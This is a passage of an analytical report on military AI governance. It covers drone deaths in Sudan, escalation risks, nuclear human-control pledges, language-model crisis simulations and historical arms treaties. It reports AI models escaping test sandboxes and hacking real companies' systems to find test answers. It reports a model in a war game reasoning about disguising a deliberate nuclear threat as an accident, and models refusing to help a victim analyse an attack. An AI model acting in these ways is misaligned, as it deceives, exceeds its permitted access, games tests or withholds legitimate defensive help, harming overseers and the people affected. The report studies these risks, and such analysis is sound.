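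Of the four cases, a framework might most plausibly have changed the outcome in this one, if it had covered decision support and the US had joined. Neither condition looks likely. Congress or the Pentagon could also have imposed the same rule without an international agreement.

States must investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces, but the law sets no deadline and does not require them to publish the results. The Pentagon's inquiry began in March and was nearly complete for months, but advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published it. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has a similar provision.

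### Sudan: many drones, little evidence of AI

The UN's human rights office has confirmed the following civilian deaths in Sudan's war between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The 2026 figures come from allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), which carries the UN's November announcement, and an earlier allAfrica account of a speech by the deputy human rights chief, Awa Dabo. The 2025 figure comes from CBS News' *75 killed in Sudan displacement camp by RSF drone strike* (2025).

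| Period | Civilians killed | Killed by drones | Drone share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 3,384 | Not given | Not given |
| January to June 2026 | 1,390 | 1,120 | 81% |
| July to October 2026 | 840 | About 520 | About 62% |

The true numbers are probably higher, because the office counts only deaths it can confirm. Drones have become the main cause of civilian deaths in the war, accounting for most of those confirmed in 2026, but total civilian deaths in the first half of the year were 59% lower than a year earlier.

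In the first half of 2026, investigators documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities. Both sides used drones. Mother Jones writes that some of them were semi-autonomous, but the UN's announcement does not mention AI or autonomy. "Semi-autonomous" could also describe a drone that flies itself to coordinates a person has entered.

Sudan is weak evidence for an AI treaty because humanitarian law already prohibits deliberate strikes on markets and hospitals, and it binds the Rapid Support Forces as well as the army. Dabo said drone attacks fell in July because of international concern about the city of El Obeid, though she called the improvement temporary. In just over two weeks from 20 October, drones carried out 29 strikes on power facilities and fuel stations in 11 states, which the UN attributes to the Rapid Support Forces.

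### Could AI make strikes more accurate?

Supporters of military AI argue that it could prevent some of these deaths. Software does not get tired or frightened, and a drone that guides itself can stay on course after jamming cuts off the pilot. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, developers claim, without giving figures, that self-targeting drones recognise objects more precisely than a remote pilot can under battlefield conditions. The drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a building instead of a propane tank, but one crash of an experimental weapon is weak evidence of how well such weapons usually work.

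The missiles in Minab hit the location the planners had selected, so better guidance would not have saved the children. AI might have helped earlier, when the planners were choosing the target. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that more AI could reduce such errors, for example by checking a target against public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 likewise predicts that AI could compare data from several sources to corroborate it.

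The signs of a school in Minab were visible from space, so a program that compared the database with recent images might have noticed the playground. But it would have needed the right images and an instruction to look for contradictions, and a reviewer would have had to act on the warning. Checking software can also make people less careful if they assume it has already done their work, as some personnel apparently did with Maven.

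Greater accuracy per strike may not reduce civilian deaths, because AI also lets an army strike more often. Suppose planners hit 100 targets and misidentify 5% of them, making five mistakes. If software halves the error rate but lets them hit 1,000 targets, they make 25. The total falls only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the number of strikes rises. In the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, the US reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets.

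A fair test would compare strikes on similar targets with and without AI, counting both the mistakes and the number of attacks. Armed forces have the data for this comparison but little reason to publish results that embarrass them. Until such results are published, the claim that AI makes strikes more accurate supports testing it as a safeguard but is a poor reason to exempt it from rules. If software that checks targets proves reliable, the existing duty to take feasible precautions may oblige commanders to use it. Unlike rules on testing and records, a blanket ban on AI in targeting would remove that protection.

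### When practice sets the norm

The absence of a framework may affect what armies come to regard as normal, even if a framework would not have prevented a particular strike. It is a small technical step from a drone that stays locked on a target its pilot chose to one that itself chooses between objects at a petrol station. *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, from the Czech public broadcaster's channel ČT24, reports that until the July strike, AI drones needed a human operator to confirm the target. Ukrainian experts have since found several similar Russian drones, which had not killed anyone.

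How states fight can also influence the law. Customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, develops when states generally act in a certain way and believe the law requires or permits it. If many armies openly used weapons that select their own targets and other governments did not object, it would be harder to argue that the law requires human control over each strike.

Israel denies that it let software pick out militants and has not defended a right to do so. Pentagon officials insist that humans decide on every target. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that a state which excuses its conduct by appealing to a rule tends to confirm the rule, even if it has broken it. States still dispute whether the law requires a human decision, and the Israeli and US denials don't prove that it does, but they suggest that openly abandoning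 human decisions would be politically damaging.

The norm may be weakening most where a human formally remains in charge. Armies can admit to using decision-support software, and planners who have assessed 1,000 targets in a few days may expect to do so again. Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now have said they are concerned about how such systems change military operations, as well as about malfunctions. Requiring a human to approve each target would not affect that change unless the rule also specified what approval involves.

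### Spread to armed groups

Cheap autonomous weapons may also reach groups that take no part in treaty talks. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told NPR that such weapons are easy to buy or build, and that individuals, armed groups and criminals could obtain them. Her remark is largely a forecast.

Russia has used Nvidia's Jetson Orin module in more than one drone, including the V2U, which also contains a Sony light sensor, an Intel wireless adapter and many Chinese parts. The module costs several hundred dollars, and Nvidia says that third-party resellers stock it widely and that it cannot track each one. In August, Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile, marked as made in March 2025, after the West had tightened its export restrictions. Sanctions have not kept these parts from Russia, a state under close scrutiny,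 which suggests that a treaty's export rules would struggle to keep them from smaller buyers.

An armed group would also need software that recognises targets, and people who could train and adapt it. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces have clearly obtained drones in large numbers, but nothing in the UN's figures indicates that any are autonomous. An international framework would affect the governments that supply such groups more than the groups themselves. It could ban states from transferring finished autonomous weapons or trained targeting software, which a group would find harder to replace than a computer sold for hobby robots.

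## Does the lack of a framework make accidental war more likely?

Nobody has shown that a mistake by an AI system has started a war. The claim that AI makes accidental war more likely rests on reasoning about how crises develop, on simulations, and on a few incidents in which AI models broke into real computer systems. An accidental war is one that neither government wanted when the crisis began. It can result from a technical fault or from a careful decision based on a false belief.

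Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of racing to superintelligence: the state that starts the race may lose it, the race may trigger a war, and humans may lose control of the resulting AI. Their account of the second danger, together with work by arms control researchers, suggests four ways a war that nobody wants could start. An agreement would help more with some of these than with others.

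### Less time to decide

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Detecting the missile and confirming the warning take up part of that time, so a president may have only minutes to decide how to respond. Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act sooner, and when one side acts faster, the other has less time to decide.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, fears that software will also narrow commanders' choices. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes commanders under pressure picking from a menu of algorithm-generated responses and overlooking options that are not on it. People under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, which psychologists call automation bias. The political scientist Denise Garcia warns in *AI in military decision-making* that leaders may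 feel forced to authorise a response before they understand what is happening.

AI could also give leaders more time to decide, since software can read radar data in seconds. A government that trusts its forces to survive a first strike can use that time to check the warning, but one that expects to lose its missiles on the ground is more likely to launch sooner.

Governments can change what they plan to do while a missile is in the air, even though no treaty can slow the missile. Kimball proposes that nuclear states move away from plans for a prompt nuclear counterattack. A state with enough missiles hidden in submarines could do this without an agreement, because it could still retaliate later. A state with few or exposed missiles would probably want limits on its rival's forces first.

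### Machines reacting to machines

When both sides automate, their systems can respond to each other before a person steps in. Suppose two navies use software to control drones that can jam, ram or fire on each other, and each program answers the other side's move one level higher on a ten-level scale of force. At ten seconds per reply, an exchange that starts at level 1 reaches level 10 after nine replies, or 90 seconds. Officers who spent ten minutes on each reply would take an hour and a half and have nine chances to stop.

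If one navy's software needs an officer's approval to go above level 5, the exchange stops there, but that navy is left one level behind and may lose drones while the officer decides. Few commanders would accept this limit if their opponent had none. If both navies adopt it, neither side's software can exploit the other's pause.

An agreement would help most on this route, because restraint puts each side at much less of a disadvantage if the other side shares it. Kimball suggests that nuclear states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. He also worries that autonomous weapons could strike sites connected with nuclear weapons and provoke a nuclear reply. He writes that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so the case shows that the danger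 is real but not that such attacks usually lead to nuclear retaliation.

### A balance of power that is hard to measure

AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about which of them would win a war. In a 1995 article that Rendall and colleagues cite, James Fearon explained why such disagreements are dangerous.

Suppose states A and B both claim a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects to gain 50 from fighting (60 minus 10) and B expects 30 (40 minus 10). Any division that gives A more than 50 and B more than 30 is better for both than a war. Now suppose each state has secret targeting software, and A puts its own chance of winning at 70% while B puts its own at 60%. A then expects 60 from a war and B expects 50, and no division of 100 can give both states that much.

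In this model, states fight only when their combined overconfidence is greater than the combined cost of war. Here, the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning add up to 130%, so their combined overconfidence is 30 points, which is more than the combined cost of 20. A nuclear war would cost both sides almost everything, so misjudging a rival's AI is more likely to start a conventional war than a nuclear one. A conventional war could still escalate if one side began to lose.

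Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. The rival could not easily use the hack to persuade the state to back down, since revealing it would let the state close the breach. Garcia notes that governments have done little to develop confidence-building measures, which are modest steps, such as notifications, that reduce misunderstanding. An agreement could require states to report how many autonomous weapons they have and which decisions they leave to software, but it would not make them disclose their hacks.

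Some scholars expect AI to reduce misperception. As Rendall and colleagues summarise their case, an advanced system might be less prone than people to emotion and faulty reasoning, and it could help monitor arms control agreements. In the example above, an accurate estimate that both sides believed would remove the reason to fight. But each government would probably train its system on its own secret data, and B would have no reason to believe an estimate that only A can examine.

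The advice could also be wrong. AI systems learn from human data and can pick up the biases of the people and states that build them. An opponent may feed them false information. The strategist Kenneth Payne has argued that software built to treat opponents as rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

### Fear of a decisive lead

Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Some analysts think that advanced AI could create this fear by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defences that let nothing through. A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent soon might feel pressure to attack before that happened.

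Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces, even from a superintelligent opponent, is a reply to this fear too. AI might also make some of those forces easier to hide. A government that accepted that its forces could be protected would have no reason to strike first, but Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to launch.

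Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a preventive war over AI is likely. Most leaders would probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they saw evidence of it. A cyber attack might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country, since the US and China lead in AI. But the US risked nuclear war in 1962 over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take a similar risk if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is disputed.

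A hotline would do little about this fear, because the threat would not be a misunderstanding. Limits on the most capable models would address it directly, but only if each side could check that the other was complying. A narrower ban on attacking nuclear warning and command systems would help reassure both sides, though preparations for a cyber attack would be hard to detect.

### Losing control of AI

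The third danger Rendall and colleagues describe does not depend on a war. Racing tempts developers to skip precautions, as in the race models, and also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the US and China to work together on safety. If several states are racing, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for all of them.

How much weight this deserves depends on how likely AI systems are to pursue goals nobody intended. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Such surveys measure opinion. Rendall and colleagues accept that the outcome is uncertain but argue that the possible loss is too large to ignore, even if the fear is probably unfounded.

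Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the US to build a lead so that it could use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan assumes China would not attack while falling behind, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They doubt the second assumption because the Trump administration has shown little concern about safety.

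Because they doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, they want the US to avoid provoking a race and to work on safety both alone and with others. Some of this work needs no treaty, because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, and each therefore has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A binding agreement would add more where making systems safe takes extra time.

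### Human control over nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

| State | Main statement | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
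| Britain, France | Joint paper with the US, August 2022 | Human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions |
| China | Joint statement with the US, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions remain under human control |
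| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Support for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |

Israel, which has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, and North Korea are not on the list. At a meeting in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only one of these commitments that the US and China made together. The Trump administration restated the American pledge in May 2026, so it has survived a change of government. Congress wrote a similar principle into the 2025 defence policy act.

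The pledges differ in scope. The American, British and French wording covers actions that inform a decision, which could include assessing a warning. The joint statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, so a president could keep to it while relying on software to judge whether an attack was under way. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), states have no shared understanding of terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". The Arms Control Association reports that the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to apply the principle.

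Keeping a "human in the loop" may guarantee little. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand". By most accounts, leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, it would give a few officers in a bunker the power to launch. Humans would still have made the final decision, but they would have relied on a machine's conclusion and had no superior to ask.

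Rendall and colleagues see Dead Hand, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think such systems might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Dead Hand may also have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch on an uncertain warning, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they died.

A treaty that only repeated the seven pledges would change little. Kimball wants states to go further by reporting regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations and allowing independent audits. These measures would help most with software that shapes a decision, because the existing pledges are weakest there.

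### Language models in simulated crises

A general-purpose model that summarises intelligence or drafts options can influence a leader without making any decision. Researchers have therefore begun testing how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time control eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade deals to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs for each of three starting scenarios, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Military strength grew with every model, even though disarmament brought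 benefits such as political stability.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never ordered a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2% of its actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7%. These models are now old, but the experiment found a pattern that later researchers could check.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, 329 turns in total, as the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. In each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. Payne also had the game occasionally replace a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew this was an accident.

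At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate moves. In one game, Claude suggested in its written reasoning that it could use its own accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. The 86% figure reflects Payne's rules, not how often real accidents happen. A more useful finding is that an accident was worst when the players had already escalated close to the highest level.

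GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is weaker evidence about the effect of decision time than it seems, because the deadline was the turn on which the game ended. The model faced imminent defeat but did not have less time to think. The games with and without deadlines also used different scenarios.

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had much less alarming results. It asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

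Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from the number of choices in each game. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 choices. If each choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the difference probably comes from the design, since Payne's players were trying to win and had to react to each other.

The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the US. The gap may reflect real differences in strategy, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

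In the arms control scenarios, GLM and Gemini rejected cooperation in about 70% of their answers. But when the researchers repeated some questions with a "none of the above" option, all 14 arms control answers that chose it proposed conditional cooperation. A yes-or-no question can therefore make a model look more opposed to a future treaty than it is.

Small changes in wording can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the rate for the English prompt to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37%. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the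 language. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and launching guaranteed victory, so the high rates partly reflect the instructions.

None of these experiments measures how likely a human government is to start a war. Leaders have to live with the consequences, and Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also cites a comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, where models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models learned from a scholarly literature that covers escalation more than de-escalation. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

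The experiments do show that a government could get different advice from an AI model on a nuclear crisis if it asked the same question twice or in another language. Officials who ask only once may not notice. Any government could require repeated tests of a model before its staff use it. An agreement would matter for the models a rival uses, because a state faces the consequences of bad advice given to its opponent as well as to its own officials.

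### Telling an accident from an attack

In 2026, companies testing their AI models' hacking skills discovered that some models had entered real computer systems outside the test. The companies had not intended this, and none of the known cases led to a confrontation between states. These cases still give some idea of what a government would face if a foreign AI system broke into its networks.

In July the start-up Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected an intrusion and suspected an AI agent. It learned only the following week that the agent came from OpenAI, according to KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. OpenAI said its models had left a supposedly isolated test environment and were looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's models to help with its defence, but they refused because their safeguards treated analysing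 an attack like carrying one out. It then used a Chinese company's model.

After this news, Anthropic reviewed its own records and disclosed three intrusions into other companies' systems. KPCW's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the earliest dated from April, and that neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed any of them before the review. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a contractor that had left the test environment connected to the internet.

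The research lab Transluce found that AI agents had apparently tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. It told the Canadian government on 28 September. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Transluce thought the agents behaved like others it had traced to OpenAI, but could not confidently say whose they were. Canada said there was no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

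A defence ministry would need to know within hours who had entered its network and whether they did so deliberately. Even in peacetime, with companies willing to cooperate, it took Hugging Face about a week to learn the source, and Canada waited months for a report that still left the source uncertain. Such a delay would be more dangerous if the intruder had reached a missile warning system, because breaking into one could be the first step of an attack.

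In the Anthropic cases, if a victim had asked the company in May whether it was responsible, the company might have honestly denied it. Similarly, the channel for AI incidents that the US announced after its September 2026 summit with China would be of little use if the government answering the call did not know what its own laboratories or cyber units had done.

A government could also carry out an attack and blame its software. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing the OpenAI models as having gone rogue, because people had chosen to switch off specific safeguards. The same objection would apply to a state that blamed its software for an attack. If other governments accepted that excuse, attackers could easily escape blame.

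An agreement could require states to isolate such tests, keep records of what their systems did, and warn an affected country as soon as they discover an intrusion. An early warning would be fairly good evidence of an accident, since an attacker that reported its own intrusion would lose its access. Even without a treaty, national laws could impose the same duties on companies. Military and intelligence units would be harder to cover, because they break into foreign systems on purpose and would have to decide which intrusions to admit.

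## What happened when earlier weapons had no treaty?

Military AI is too new to show what happens over decades without an agreement, but earlier weapons have longer histories. States have raced to build some of them, agreed to limits, and sometimes dropped those limits later. But governments tend to sign treaties when they already want to stop building a weapon, so any restraint that follows may have other causes.

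### Battleships before and after 1922

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet. Britain depended on the sea for food and trade, so it built more ships in response. In 1906 it completed HMS Dreadnought, which outclassed every earlier battleship, including Britain's own, and so gave Germany a chance to catch up. When war came in August 1914, Britain had 29 ships of the new type and Germany 17.

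Britain and Germany tried to reach a naval agreement. In February 1912 a British minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin for talks, but Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain refused. Germany was by then putting more money into its army, so the naval race had slowed before the First World War began. The race had pushed Britain towards France and Russia, but the war started over a crisis in the Balkans. A naval agreement might have improved relations without preventing the war.

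After the First World War, the US, Britain and Japan began another naval race. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, half of them still under construction. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the US and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also stopped almost all construction of new capital ships for ten years. All five governments wanted to save money, and none of them could easily hide a battleship, which took years to build.

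The navies scrapped ships, but they also built large cruisers, and a second agreement limited the number of those only in 1930. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty in two years, and in 1937 it started building the battleship Yamato, nearly twice the treaty's size limit. The treaty held back battleships for about 15 years, until Japan decided it wanted more than its share.

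Most arms treaties let states withdraw on similar terms. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compared the exit terms of agreements from the Washington treaty to the Paris climate accord. None of them sets criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has served its purpose, and most of the exit terms cover a single state leaving early.

### Nuclear warheads and the end of New START

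The first American plan to put atomic energy under international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve US dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts it with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing work by Boudreaux and colleagues to explain that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

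In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to the first limits on their long-range nuclear forces, which satellites could by then check. But the agreement limited missile launchers, not warheads, and both sides fitted several warheads to each missile. Between 1972 and 1986, the US stockpile of warheads of all kinds fell from about 26,500 to about 23,000, while the Soviet stockpile grew from about 14,500 to about 40,000.

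The US and Russia now hold a little over 5,000 nuclear warheads each. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of bilateral treaties for the reduction from Cold War levels, but the end of the Cold War also deserves much of the credit. The American stockpile fell by about half between 1990 and 1994, before START I, the first treaty to require deep cuts in long-range weapons, entered into force that December. In 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspectors.

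The treaties added predictability. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Each could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data. Even so, the US State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead cap during parts of 2024. Both countries thus largely kept to the limits without inspections, even while on opposite sides of a war. One reason, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, is that both had planned their new weapons expecting the limits to last.

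New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the US and Russia without a treaty limit on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but the US did not reply, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*. On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no limits, Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

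The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two countries' deployed arsenals could nearly double if both loaded every available warhead, though it considers this highly unlikely. Bombers could receive weapons within days or weeks, but submarines would need many months, so it is too early to tell whether the end of the treaty will restart an arms race.

China has never accepted treaty limits on its long-range nuclear weapons. For most of its time as a nuclear power it kept only a few hundred warheads, but since 2020 its stockpile has nearly tripled to just over 600, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US research group. The lack of limits meant that China broke no promise by expanding, but it cannot by itself explain the expansion, because China had no such limits in the earlier period either.

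### Biological weapons and the Soviet breach

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the US in 1969, before any treaty required it. American officials considered them unreliable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Because biological weapons had little value, it was easy for governments to agree on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It bans their development, production and stockpiling but doesn't provide for inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

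The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s it worked through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and tens of thousands of people eventually took part. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. A senior scientist defected in 1989 with details of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

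Other states did change their behaviour, including the US, which had destroyed its stocks. But the convention could not reassure anyone who was already suspicious. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before he defected, recalled officials telling its scientists that the Americans were cheating too. Diplomats tried from 1995 to add inspections, until the US rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared for its own commercial and defence secrets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the convention as a parallel for AI and concludes that limits without credible verification may add little security.

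### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could blind soldiers. A Chinese company was offering one for sale in 1995, and the US had its own portable system. After a campaign by the International Committee of the Red Cross and Sweden, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness in October 1995. The US had dropped its opposition weeks earlier, and it cancelled its portable system the same month as the ban. More than 100 states have since joined the ban, including the US, China and Russia, and no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale.

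Governments gave up little by banning blinding lasers. Armies had other ways to disable soldiers, and no government wanted its own troops blinded. Armies also kept the lasers they needed most, such as those that measure distance and guide bombs, and lasers that dazzle temporarily remained legal. Blinding lasers might have stayed rare without the ban. Still, the ban is a success for the forum that later failed to agree on autonomous weapons. States reached it by consensus before any army depended on the weapon.

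### Landmines

Armies had used anti-personnel mines for decades, and by the mid-1990s they were killing or injuring many thousands of civilians a year. In May 1996 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed only to restrict mines, since some members would not accept a ban. That October Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty outside the CCW, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Some campaigners now want a treaty on autonomous weapons to be negotiated outside the CCW too.

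Members of the Mine Ban Treaty destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and legal trade in them almost ended. Recorded casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The US never joined, but it had stopped exporting mines in 1992 and used almost none after 1991. Russia, China and India also stayed out.

Russia then laid mines on a huge scale in its war in Ukraine, and the US began sending its own mines to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Recorded casualties were back to about 6,000 in 2024.

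The five states behaved as the race models predict. They gave up the weapon while war seemed unlikely and wanted it back when a neighbour that had never accepted the ban looked dangerous. But most members are far from Russia and have stayed in the treaty. A treaty without the main military powers can therefore change what many countries do, though it is weakest where a member faces an armed rival outside it.

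### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have tested whether arms races lead to war, using records of disputes in which states threatened or used force. In 1979 Michael Wallace compared disputes that followed an arms race with those that did not, and found that disputes after an arms race nearly always became wars. Paul Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's measure of an arms race, which may also have counted build-ups by only one side. Wallace had also split the two world wars into separate pairs of countries, which made up many of the wars in his data. Diehl used a different measure in 1983 and found no clear link between arms races and war.

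In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Sample tried to resolve the disagreement by combining different measures and sets of disputes. The table shows one combination, for disputes involving major powers. The last row uses newer data on confrontations between strategic rivals.

| Research | Disputes after a race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
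| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

If arms races had no connection with war, a gap as large as Sample's would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. Sample also found that removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference.

Most of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race ended without war, and 17 of Sample's 31 wars had no race before them. If races caused the entire difference in how often disputes became wars, then without races about 4 of the 53 would have become wars instead of 14, which is ten fewer wars out of 31. This estimate leaves out any disputes that the races themselves provoked.

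Scholars still disagree about whether arms races lead to war, mainly because states may arm when they already expect to fight. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that the link could be direct, indirect or spurious, and asked for tests that accounted for other causes. Long-standing rivalry, for example, could produce both the arms and the war. Sample found in 2012 that mutual build-ups made war more likely between both rivals and non-rivals, but Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl had reached a different conclusion in 2011. In a later historical study, *Anticipating War?*, Sample (2016) found that states do make final preparations because they expect war, but only after relations have worsened over time. This fits the view that arming is one of several steps that make war more likely. Ioannis Nioutsikos thinks the debate has reached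 a stalemate.

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), however, covered 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher spending did not make conflict more likely in the short run. A 12% increase in spending was associated with a 2% fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. The likelihood fell by 3.6% for democracies but rose by 0.84% for autocracies.

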